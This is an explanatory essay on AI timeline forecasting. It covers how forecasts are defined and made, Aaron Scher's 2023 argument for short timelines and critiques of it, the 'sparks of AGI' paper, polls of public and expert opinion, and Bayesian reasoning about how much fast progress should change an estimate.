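# Short AI timelines argued from recent progress, and how much weight extrapolation deserves

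## What an AI timeline is and how people estimate one

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, most often the ability to do nearly all the mental work that people do. Anyone who plans years ahead around AI relies on one, whether the plan is a law, a safety research programme or a career. Until recently, a forecast that fell within the next few decades needed a long defence. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls an 8,500-word post from 2016 that argued for a chance above 10% by 2036.

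That changed in 2022 and 2023, when language models, programs that learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write and code, improved very quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 the following March, and many people who tried them concluded that human-level AI was closer than they had thought. *Some Intuitions Around Short AI Timelines Based on Recent Progress* (2023), a deliberately informal forum post by Aaron Scher, set out this reasoning. In Scher's view, someone who combines several methods should give extrapolation from current systems and recent progress at least 20% of the weight and at most 95%. The rest would go to other approaches, chiefly structured models, which estimate what human-level AI requires and when developers will achieve it.

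The meaning of "short" has changed. Before ChatGPT, according to Toner, people with short timelines thought very advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, and people with long timelines saw no sign that it would arrive in the next 30. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that many defenders of long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which is roughly what used to count as a short timeline.

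### A distribution over years

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over arrival dates, with some chance of arrival by 2030, a larger chance by 2050, and some chance of never. People usually state it as a single year, typically the median, which is the year by which they think arrival is 50% likely.

A median doesn't show how a forecaster spreads probability across the years. Suppose that at the end of 2026 two people both give 2040 as their median. The first thinks current methods will either succeed soon or stall, and puts 35% on the next five years and 15% on the nine after that. The second expects steady progress with much left to do, and puts 5% on the next five years and 45% on the following nine. The first therefore thinks a five-year project is seven times as likely to finish too late as the second does.

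Real forecasts differ in the same way. The research group Epoch AI reviewed published timelines and put them on a common scale. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, had a median of 2039, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who built one of the best-known structured models, had a personal median of 2040. But the chance by 2030 was 29% in the Metaculus forecast and 15% in Cotra's. Some of Epoch AI's figures are approximate because it fitted curves to fill gaps in what forecasters had published. Forecasts can differ even more at the late end. In Samotsvety (2023), a forecast by a team with a strong record in prediction contests, two members shared a median of 2037, but one reached 90% by 2075 and the other only by 2250.

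Most of these distributions have a long tail to the right, since AI cannot arrive earlier than now but could take centuries. The most likely year therefore tends to fall before the median. Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, the 10% point was 2027, and the 90% point was some time after 2050. Ord argues that someone who hears "four years" from such a forecaster will probably take it to mean three to five, and will consider the forecast refuted if AI has not arrived by the sixth year.

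### What the forecasts are about

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that does nearly all human cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Forecasters differ on the details. Scher had in mind about 99% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 2023. Toner prefers "human-level AI" to "AGI" because it is obviously vague, which prompts listeners to ask "human-level at what?"

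One answer is to take a single person as the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult and divides that adult's cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, based on a theory that underlies most modern intelligence tests. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper distinguishes this human-level standard from an "economy-level" one, which would cover the specialised know-how of a whole workforce. The choice of standard affects the estimated date, because no single adult can do surgery, wire a house and prove new theorems.

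Surveys of researchers have mostly used something closer to the economy-level standard. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) used "high-level machine intelligence" as its target, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) used a lower threshold in one version of their question, which required only that machines can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

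Cotra defines transformative AI by its effects, as software whose impact on the world is at least as profound as that of the industrial revolution. In AXRP's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said the definition has the advantage of isolating what people care about, but granted that planning needs a more specific picture of the system. The definition also doesn't specify whether the effects must already have happened. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* dates the arrival of transformative AI to when a laboratory has AI capable of such a transformation, which could be well before the transformation itself.

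The choice among these targets can move a forecast by decades. In the 2022 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2060, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every *occupation* by 2164. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two events ought to arrive at nearly the same time. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. It may be largely a framing effect, but the questions also differed in other ways. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the occupation question came after questions about particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver.

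The superforecasters, people with proven accuracy on short-run questions, were no more consistent. Rose Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes a 2022 tournament in which their median forecast for "advanced AI" was 2060. This meant a system that could pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to detect that it was an AI. In a survey afterwards, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, which the organisers defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound change. They gave a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by then, defined as world output growing more than 15% in a year. Cotra had considered transformative AI easier to achieve than AI that outperforms people at everything, because machines that merely complement workers could bring it about. When it was defined by a growth threshold, the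 superforecasters treated it as harder to achieve than AGI.

A forecaster can also change what they are forecasting. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved the median from about 2050 to about 2040 and listed the reasons in rough order of importance. The first was a lower bar for what the AI would have to be able to do. Cotra had pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 it seemed enough to Cotra for AI to automate most AI research, because the faster research would soon produce the remaining abilities.

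### Compute, algorithms and benchmarks

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, used to train a model. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Forecasters count in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. In a passage that Scher quotes, staff at the AI company Anthropic expected the compute used to train the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years. That is three orders of magnitude, or roughly a factor of four every year.

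Forecasters care about this growth because of scaling laws, which are patterns researchers have measured in training. As a model's size, training data and compute increase, its error in predicting text falls along a smooth and fairly predictable curve. Scaling laws don't by themselves establish which tasks a model with a given error can do. The curves are also open to revision. Cotra acknowledged in the 2022 update that the original model assumed a network ten times larger would need about six times as much training data, while DeepMind's 2022 results suggested ten times as much.

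Algorithmic progress means better methods, which let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Its speed is hard to estimate. Cotra's model assumed that the compute requirement halves roughly every two and a half years, a factor of 16 in a decade. Readers of the update cited a measurement on image recognition, where the requirement halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, a pace that would give a factor of about 180 in a decade. Cotra chose the slower rate, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow, well-defined test but cannot yet do that for transformative AI.

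Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If a developer uses ten times the compute and methods three times as efficient, effective compute grows thirtyfold. Current structured models often use this quantity. For instance, the model behind *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

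These are all inputs or measures of efficiency. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, to compare what AI systems can do. Scher's main example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from high-school history to college physics.

### Three ways of forecasting

The simplest method is extrapolation, which means assuming that a measured trend in the abilities of AI systems, such as benchmark scores, will continue. Forecasters can update these estimates as soon as new systems are measured, but the estimates depend on the trend lasting and on the measure being close enough to what is being forecast.

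A structured model calculates a date from stated assumptions, so readers can replace any they reject. Cotra's biological anchors model uses brains and evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative system, then estimates when a developer could afford that compute. Scher objects that such models are often "divorced from current systems", so they have no input for an observation such as GPT-4 passing an exam.

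The third method is judgement. A person or group gives dates or probabilities without an explicit model, as survey respondents and Metaculus users do. Forecasters can draw on anything, including the other two methods, so it is hard to say what a given forecast is based on. Samotsvety reported that some members still put substantial weight on simple statistical rules, but that the group as a whole had moved towards imagining AI progress year by year. It also reported that its members had spent significant time using the latest systems.

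These methods overlap. Biological anchors also extrapolates, since it projects hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. It uses those projections as inputs to a calculation, whereas forecasters who argue from recent progress project the abilities of AI systems.

Forecasters also differ in the evidence they use. Some take the inside view and reason from the details of the case, here the compute, algorithms and money going into AI. Others take the outside view, setting most of those details aside and looking at how similar efforts turned out. A basic tool for the outside view is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures in a row. If each year from 1956, when AI became a research field, to 2020 counts as one failed attempt, there have been 65 failures and the chance of success in 2021 is 1/67, or about 1.5%.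 Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model refines this rule, partly because Laplace's version would have given the first year of AI research a 50% chance of success.

Inside-view and outside-view models produced very different dates. In Epoch AI's review, the inside-view biological anchors model gave a 47% chance by 2050, while Davidson's outside-view model gave 11%, with a median beyond 2100. Epoch AI attributes the gap largely to the heavy tails of outside-view models, which put much of the probability on arrival centuries from now, in case AI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen. The judgement-based forecasts in the review were mostly closer to those of the inside-view models, and often even earlier.

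### Where the medians stood around the release of ChatGPT

Four forecasts, with numbers taken from Epoch AI's review, give a starting point. Only Samotsvety's came after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

| Forecast | Date made | Target | Chance by 2030 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 2020 | Compute for transformative AI becomes affordable | 8% | 2052 |
| AI Impacts survey | June–August 2022 | Machines better and cheaper than workers at every task | 12% | 2059 |
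| Metaculus | October 2022 | A single system that passes a set of tests | 29% | 2039 |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | A system that passes a demanding Turing test | 28% | 2043 |

The survey drew on the most people. AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied, some only in part. Each respondent to the main question gave three pairs of years and probabilities. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Cleaning the data later moved the result from 2059 to 2060, the figure Grace and colleagues use. The phrasing of the question also affected the answers. In the 2023 round, the median was 17 years away among people who named a year for a given probability, and 34 years away among people who named a probability for a given year.

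Samotsvety's figure comes from eight people, whose medians ranged from 2034 to 2060. The group's average was 2041, but Epoch AI combined the same answers differently and got 2043. Samotsvety cautioned that its track record comes mostly from questions that resolve within a year.

The four forecasts define their targets differently, so the twenty-year gap between Metaculus and the survey is only partly a disagreement about AI. Samotsvety's system would pass a Turing test if at least half the judges found it more human than at least a third of the human participants, who would rank in the top 5% for general knowledge and could consult experts. The Metaculus question also includes a two-hour Turing test. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus criteria, that test can include images and audio as well as text. A machine could pass either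 test and still be unable to do every job more cheaply than a person. Metaculus also had an easier question about "weakly general" AI, and Hadshar notes that its median in October 2022 was 2028. In 2026, the forecasts for the two Metaculus questions were still about three years apart.

Convergence Analysis nonetheless treats forecasts of all these milestones as evidence about transformative AI, on the grounds that once AI reaches any of them, transformative AI has either arrived or is very near. Epoch AI is more wary of averaging forecasts of slightly different things. That caution applies especially to biological anchors, which estimates when a training run will become affordable. Cotra expected that date to be too early as a guide to the next few years, because data, testing or regulation could hold developers back even if they had the compute, and too late as a guide to the distant future,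 because someone would probably have found another route by then.

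## The argument from the progress of 2022 and 2023

Scher started following AI at the beginning of 2022 and wrote the post a little over a year later. Its central argument, only a few sentences long, is that the previous 15 months had brought a lot of progress and that more money and people were coming. Scher found it hard to imagine many more years like 2022 before human-level AI, and estimated that it was "maybe 3-12 years" away, which from spring 2023 means 2026 to 2035.

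Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. Between early 2022 and spring 2023, the abilities of AI systems rose very fast.
2. More talent, effort and money will go into improving AI in every later year than in 2022, so the pace will hold or rise.
3. Only a few more years at that pace separate current systems from human level.

If all three are true, human-level AI should arrive in roughly 3 to 12 years.

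Premise 1 depends on whether exam scores and demonstrations measure the abilities that matter, and it doesn't settle how much a surprised observer should change their estimate. Premise 2 combines two claims, and Scher states only the one about talent, effort and money. Whether the pace holds depends on how long those inputs can grow and how much progress each extra dollar still buys. The hardest question, under premise 3, is whether more progress of the same kind leads to human-level ability at all.

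The forecast depends heavily on the second premise. Call the progress made in 2022 one unit, and suppose that human level is 12 units away. At a steady pace, AI reaches it in 12 years. If the pace rises by 20% a year, it takes a little under seven. If the pace falls by 10% a year, AI never gets there, because yearly gains of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on never add up to more than 10. The distance is also uncertain. Scher does not measure it or give a probability for the range of 3 to 12 years.

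Scher says regulation or "warning shots" (incidents alarming enough to change how people treat AI) could break the trend. Scher considers further warning shots likely but is not optimistic about the response to them.

### What happened in those 15 months

Scher's evidence for the first premise is a list of advances, put together from memory.

| Advance | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | With a fixed compute budget, a smaller model trained on more text beats a larger one trained on less |
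| DALL-E 2 and similar systems | Models could make convincing pictures from a written description |
| CICERO (Meta) | An AI could negotiate with human players in the board game Diplomacy |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Training on people's ratings of its answers made a language model much more usable |
| Med-PaLM (Google) | A language model could get a passing score on the US medical licensing exam |
| LLaMA (Meta) and Alpaca (Stanford) | Fairly small models could be powerful, and the public could get hold of them |
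| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | One general model could far outscore its competitors on many benchmarks |
| Auto-GPT and GPT-4 plugins | Within weeks of GPT-4's release, people were connecting it to outside tools and giving it goals to pursue |

The list is impressive for so short a period, but not every item on it is a new ability. Med-PaLM and GPT-4 did things that earlier language models could not. Chinchilla was a finding about how to train models, and by Scher's account it popularised scaling laws that some people already knew. Scher says the same of ChatGPT, whose training method had existed for a while. LLaMA and Alpaca mostly changed who could use powerful models.

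This matters because the argument depends on the rate of progress. If some of what arrived in 2022 was older work becoming visible, then 2022 was a less productive year than it seemed, and human level is more "years like 2022" away. Scher concedes a version of this, writing that part of the year was spent catching up with advances from the previous couple of years. Anyone who first looked closely at AI when ChatGPT came out would have had even more to catch up on, and could easily have mistaken several years of progress for a few months of it.

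### One fact about each planet

Scher worried that people who live through events judge them badly, and proposed a thought experiment as a remedy. In it, you visit a series of alien civilisations much like Earth, learn one fact about each civilisation's AI, and estimate from that fact alone how long it will take to reach AGI.

On one planet, a major technology company has just published a paper about "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in its best system. Scher would give that planet a timeline of 1 to 8 years. On another, people have used coding assistants for a couple of years and now code in about half the time. Scher would give that planet 2 to 11 years, while admitting that "half" is a generous reading of the data from Earth. On a third, AI scores on the MMLU exam have risen so quickly that, if the trend continues, they will soon pass experts' scores.

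The inhabitants of a fourth planet show the visitor charts of students and research. Between 2011 and 2021, the number of bachelor's and master's degrees awarded each year in science and engineering almost doubled. AI master's degrees and AI publications about doubled, while AI doctorates barely grew. Scher gives no range for this planet and admits that the trends "aren't that crazy". Doubling in a decade is about 7% growth a year, which is weak evidence that effort is surging, although the charts stop before ChatGPT's release.

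One commenter found the device confusing and objected to the "sparks" planet in particular. A paper about what one system can do doesn't show how long its makers took to get there or whether they can go further. Suppose two planets have the same system, but on one the best system five years earlier could hardly write a coherent paragraph, while on the other the system is the product of 40 years of slow refinement. The same paper could describe the system on either planet, but nobody would make the same forecast for both.

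Scher replied that the exercise is to estimate how long a possible world has left, given that it looks a fair amount like Earth and that someone there has written a "sparks of AGI" paper. Even knowing little else about such worlds, Scher thought they didn't have very many years left.

With this reply, the estimate can stand, but it rests on different support. A world that looks like Earth presumably has a similar recent history, including a similar rate of progress. The visitor is then reasoning from much more than one fact, and brings the same background knowledge to every planet. That is partly why the ranges for the different planets are similar, so their agreement shouldn't count as several independent pieces of evidence. No one has watched an Earth-like world reach AGI, so there are also no observed frequencies to base an estimate on. A visitor who already believes that such worlds need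 another 50 years can read the same paper and still believe it.

The thought experiment is useful, if at all, as a check on consistency. Someone whose AI timeline is five years for the alien planet and 40 for Earth should be able to name the facts about Earth that explain the difference.

The commenter's objection applies less to the coding planet, because the one fact about it includes a speed and suggests a mechanism. If AI helps people build better AI, progress could speed up even without more money or staff. The same commenter thought that Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, was by far the most important example of AI speeding up AI research. But researchers do more than write code. Even if assistants halve the time spent coding, a researcher who codes for 40% of the week would get back only a fifth of the week.

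### The "sparks" paper and its critics

The paper on Scher's first planet is real. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, gave a group of its researchers an early version of GPT-4 to experiment with. Cade Metz (2023) describes their work in *Microsoft Says New A.I. Shows Signs of Human Reasoning*, a New York Times report that the Khaleej Times reprinted. The group, led by Sébastien Bubeck, spent several months collecting examples of the system's complex behaviour. In March 2023 it published a 155-page paper arguing that the system was a step towards AGI.

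The researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and it suggested arranging the eggs in three rows on the book and laying the laptop on top. It wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes and a program to assess a person's risk of diabetes from blood tests and other data. It also wrote a program that drew a unicorn, and when the researchers deleted the code for the horn and asked for a unicorn again, it put the horn back. Bubeck said that GPT-4 could do many, if not most, of the things he had expected it to fail at.

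A collection like this can show that a system is versatile, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the system fails, because the researchers chose what to try and what to print. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told Metz that the paper was an example of companies turning the research format into publicity, and pointed out that its introduction describes the approach as subjective and informal. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that text like GPT-4's had to come from anything like human reasoning, and said that everybody anthropomorphises complicated machines. Even Ece Kamar, a Microsoft researcher, said the behaviours were "not always consistent".

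Outsiders could not check the results either, because Microsoft had tested a more powerful version than the one on sale. In *Pride goes before destruction, a haughty spirit before a fall*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about GPT-4's training data, so nobody could tell whether the system had worked out an answer or had been trained on something very similar. He also thought Microsoft's central claim was too vague to test, and asked whether a calculator might count as an early and incomplete AGI. In his view GPT-4, like its predecessors, made things up, was unreliable and was poor at complex planning.

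Later in 2023, McCoy, Yao and colleagues at Princeton tested GPT-4 in a way that partly got around the secrecy. In *Embers of Autoregression*, they reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do better when a task or its answer is common in such text, even if the rare version is no harder. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eleven tasks. In one, the model had to decode a simple cipher that replaces each letter with another a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 got 51% right when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. In another example, GPT-4 correctly multiplied a number by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31.

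A person who can do the first sum can do the second, so people who watch GPT-4 succeed at a familiar task tend to credit it with a more general skill than it has. That is a good reason to discount the "sparks" examples and, to some extent, the exam results on Scher's list. But McCoy and colleagues looked for tasks that would trip GPT-4 up, so their results don't measure how often it failed in ordinary use. The reply to Scher's planet also applies here, because a list of GPT-4's failures in 2023 is a snapshot too, and gives no more information about the rate of improvement than a list of its successes.

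### Opinion as evidence

Scher also appealed to public opinion. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked on Twitter when "superintelligent general AI (AGI)" would arrive. Of about 270,000 responses, 61% chose 1 to 10 years and another 21% chose 10 to 20. Scher took this as a sign that much of the public thought AGI was near, and guessed that people were mostly extrapolating from GPT-4.

A commenter objected that Fridman's followers are not a representative sample. Scher agreed, but thought the poll's size still counted for a fair amount, since it was at least ten times as large as any other on the subject. The size shouldn't count for much, because more votes from the same audience would not make that audience resemble the public. With 270,000 responses, the random error is about a fifth of a percentage point, but that figure only describes how precisely the poll measures the views of followers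 who chose to vote.

Better samples do show that Americans expect AGI soon, but they cast doubt on Scher's explanation. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not yet exist, so the respondents were not extrapolating from large language models.

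*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) put similar questions to a representative sample of 1,099 US adults in mid-2023. According to the Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the median answers were two years until AGI and five until human-level AI. The survey deliberately left both terms undefined. Specialists often treat them as the same thing, so the three-year gap suggests that respondents had something looser in mind. The medians also exclude everyone who answered "never", which makes them shorter. Answers also depend heavily on the question. When the polling company Public First asked about a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, only 55% of Americans expected it, almost the same share as a year earlier.

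In the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers' median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single round, to 2047, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, in a later panel, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53% over repeated rounds, while the public's forecasts hardly changed.

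Expert opinion that responds to events is more informative than public opinion that doesn't. But if researchers changed their minds because of ChatGPT and GPT-4, their new median estimate largely reflects their judgement of those same systems. Treating it as a further reason alongside Scher's list of advances would count the evidence twice.

People inside the laboratories might know something that isn't on the list. Scher quotes Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which says that GPT-3 used about 250 times more compute than GPT-2, and guesses that the best models of early 2023 used another 50 times more than GPT-3. The company expected a larger increase than either over the next five years, and many of its staff felt that a jump of that size could bring human-level performance on most tasks. Anthropic also noted that in 2019 its founders had thought logical reasoning, long-term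 memory or the handling of images as well as text might stop progress, and that by 2023 they considered several of these "walls" to have fallen.

Anthropic was prepared to defend a chance of more than 10% within a decade. A commenter pointed out that many people who think about AI timelines already believed that. Scher suspected the company of understating its view to avoid seeming strange, and thought its reasoning implied something closer to 25% within five years and 50% within ten. That may be right, but then the short timeline comes from Scher's interpretation of the passage. Scher also assumed that OpenAI staff saw a significant chance of AGI before 2030, but admitted having almost no evidence for this.

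Scher also lists reasons why insiders would lean towards early dates. They work in an insular community focused on AGI, they want their work to be important, and their employers benefit from hype when raising money. They also presumably chose the job because they thought AGI was feasible. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI at Cambridge, made the same point to Fortune (2025), saying that people very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies betting on them. Anthropic itself acknowledged the problem, writing that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development".

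Scher answers that insiders are biased but also have much better evidence than everyone else. They surely do have better evidence about unreleased models. But Anthropic stated that the facts behind its estimate were available to anyone, and that its staff disagreed mostly about how much ability a given jump in compute would bring. On that question insiders added their intuition, which is where self-selection would bias them most. Their testimony would be stronger if it came with predictions that outsiders could check within a year or two.

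### From possible to probable

The commenter who questioned the poll and the planets also concluded that the post is evidence that short timelines are *possible*, but not strong evidence that they are *probable*. This seems fair. Rapid progress, growing investment and confident insiders are what one would expect if AGI were five years away, but one might also see them if AGI were 30 years away and the field were in the middle of a productive decade. To favour the earlier date, one needs some reason to think that little progress remains to be made, and for that the post relies on Scher's sense that there can't be many more years of such rapid progress before AGI.

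Scher might answer that the post was meant as only one input among several, and that refusing to learn from visible progress until someone has built a proper model is also dangerous. The post imagines everyone dropping dead while staring at a graph showing that AI is five orders of magnitude short of compute.

A real possibility of AGI within ten years justifies preparing for it, but it doesn't justify neglecting work that would pay off later. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues that people who work to reduce existential risk put too much emphasis on plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years.

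The commenter recommended several other posts as better arguments for "probable". One of them, *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer porby, came out before ChatGPT and gave a median date of about 2030 for AGI. Porby defined AGI a little differently from Scher, as AI capable enough to threaten humanity's future if someone misused it or if its goals were wrong. Such AI might come well before AI that can do 99% of human cognitive tasks.

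The argument starts from how crude the existing systems were. GPT-3 produces text one small piece at a time and does the same amount of computation for each piece. Some problems, such as dividing whole numbers, need more computation as the numbers get longer, so some divisions will always be too long for GPT-3 to do in a single step, however much training it gets. Yet it could write working code and passable stories. From this, porby concludes that "we've already captured way too much of intelligence with way too little effort".

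porby also argued that machine learning was still an immature field, because researchers often improved their systems by following hunches they couldn't explain, and talented newcomers made real contributions within months. A rival to the transformer (the design behind GPT-3) seemed to work about as well at similar sizes, so if one line of research stalled, another could take over. Chinchilla showed that developers would need far more training data, but on porby's reasoning it was still good news for progress, because few developers had seriously tried to use data well and there were probably easy gains to find.

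This gives premise 3 the support that Scher's post lacks. If crude methods have come this far and researchers have barely begun to improve them, the remaining distance may well be short. Foundation for American Innovation's *Why AGI Is Closer than You Think* (2023) also tries to make AGI seem likely in advance, without relying on particular benchmark results. Porby's version is weakest where it moves from what GPT-3 could do to "intelligence" in general. Predicting text may have captured the parts of intelligence that are easiest to get from text. In that case, success with crude methods is evidence about those parts, and the rest could be much harder.

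porby also challenges people with late medians to check their own consistency. In 2008 porby would have guessed 2080 or 2090 for AGI. The victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over professional Go players brought that forward to about 2050, and GPT-3 and the results of 2022 brought it to about 2030. Now take someone whose median in 2022 is 2080. If the past decade didn't surprise them, they must have an unusually good model of AI progress and should be able to predict the next few years. If it did surprise them, their median ought to have been much later before the surprise. Someone who would never have accepted a date that late has reason to doubt the one they hold now.

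The check can expose a forecaster who has settled on a date because it sounds reasonable. It doesn't determine how many years a given surprise should shift the forecast, and porby's move from 2050 to 2030 depends on that number as much as any other forecaster's revision does. porby describes the resulting probabilities as a snapshot of intuitions.

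## When fast progress should change an estimate

porby's consistency check leaves open how far a given surprise should move a forecast. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, supplies the missing step. In its odds form it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false.

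Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. She thinks a year of fast progress has a probability of 0.6 if AGI is that close and 0.3 if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio of a fast year is 2. If the year turns out fast, her odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2, and her probability from 20% to 33%. A slow year has a probability of 0.4 if AGI is close and 0.7 if it isn't, a ratio of 4/7. If the year turns out slow, her odds fall from 1:4 to 1:7, and her probability from 20% to 12.5%.

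Before the year starts, she should give a fast year a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 36%. So her estimate has a 36% chance of ending at 33% and a 64% chance of ending at 12.5%. The average of the two, weighted by those chances, is 20%, where she began. This holds for any numbers. If she expected next year's evidence to raise her probability on average, she would already have a reason to raise it today.

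A second forecaster also starts at 20% but has followed the field for years, and he thought a fast year was 90% likely whether AGI was near or far. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a fast year leaves his estimate at 20%, although the same year should shorten the first forecaster's timeline.

Prior expectations also limit how much a forecaster's estimate can change. If a forecaster gave an event probability *p*, seeing it happen can multiply their other probabilities by at most 1/*p*. Someone who thought a fast year was 90% likely can raise a 20% probability of AGI to just over 22% at most, however closely they think fast progress and AGI are connected.

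Surprising progress should shorten someone's timeline only if they would have thought that progress more likely with AGI near than with AGI far off. Suppose someone gave a 5% chance to AI producing convincing pictures in 2022, and would have said 5% whether AGI was ten years away or fifty. The pictures should surprise them but not change their timeline. Scher's list of advances can't show how much a reader should update, because that depends on what the reader expected at the start of 2022.

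### Changes of mind that people can see coming

Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) applies this reasoning to a pattern that many people noticed around the release of GPT-4. People try a new model, find it better than the last one and become much more worried about a catastrophe caused by AI. If they had expected models to improve about that much, they should already have been that worried. Carlsmith is writing about the probability of catastrophe, but the same arithmetic applies to timelines.

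He first points out that Bayes' rule does allow people to predict the *direction* of their next update. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate won an election can be 99% sure that opening the newspaper will make them more confident. The 99% chance of gaining one percentage point balances the 1% chance of losing 99. Similarly, the first forecaster above can be 64% confident that the coming year will lengthen her timeline a little.

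Carlsmith then shows how people go wrong. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the probability of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, which is 42%. But GPT-6 is far away and doesn't feel like much, so when you imagine it being scary smart, you say 20% instead of 50%, and your overall estimate is 18%. Then GPT-6 arrives, it is as smart as you expected, and you jump to 50%. You were right to be impressed by GPT-6, but your earlier estimate of 18% was too low.

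Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. He had expected language models to improve quickly and had no theory that predicted a slowdown, but part of him was still surprised when he used the new ones. In an earlier report he had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of suitably advanced AI by then at 65%, which implied a risk of only about 8% if such AI was built. But he expected that if he actually faced machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk would suggest.

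A forecaster can run the same test on a timeline by imagining that next year's best model does what they expect and writing down the date they would then give for AGI. If that date is clearly earlier than their current one, and no slower outcome would move it late enough to compensate, they should change their estimate now. Carlsmith also offers a quick check that follows from the limit above. Nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-*x* chance that one of their probabilities will ever grow *x* times larger. Someone who gives AGI by 2036 a 2% chance should therefore be at least 90% sure of never giving it 20%. Anyone who made a jump of that size in 2022 or 2023 either saw something they would have called very unlikely or had started from a bad number. Carlsmith would rather they said "oops" than defended the old number for consistency.

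The test assumes that your later reaction will be sensible. Carlsmith's counterexample is a person with a fear of flying who knows that, once on the plane, they will think a crash much more likely. They shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith still tends to trust his future self about AI, because he will have seen more by then. That trust seems reasonable for reactions to what a model can do, but less so for reactions to how it feels to talk to one. If Gopnik is correct that everybody anthropomorphises complicated machines, part of the surprise people felt on first using ChatGPT was a reaction to its conversational style, and nobody should build that part into a forecast in advance.

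### People who had only begun to pay attention

Under Bayes' rule, people should update on evidence that is new to them, even if experts already knew it. Someone who last thought about AI in 2019 and tried ChatGPT at the end of 2022 had learned a lot, and if their earlier forecast was made without knowing about GPT-3, it ought to have changed when they learned about it. One objection to the short timelines of 2022 and 2023 is that many of the people who adopted them had only just started following AI, but that isn't a reason for them to ignore the evidence.

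Newcomers catching up on research, as Scher was, can mistake several years of progress for one. Someone who mistakes three years of progress for one overestimates the pace by a factor of three, and will expect progress that would take twelve years at the true pace to take only four. When a thousand newcomers change their minds after catching up on the same research, there is still only one body of evidence.

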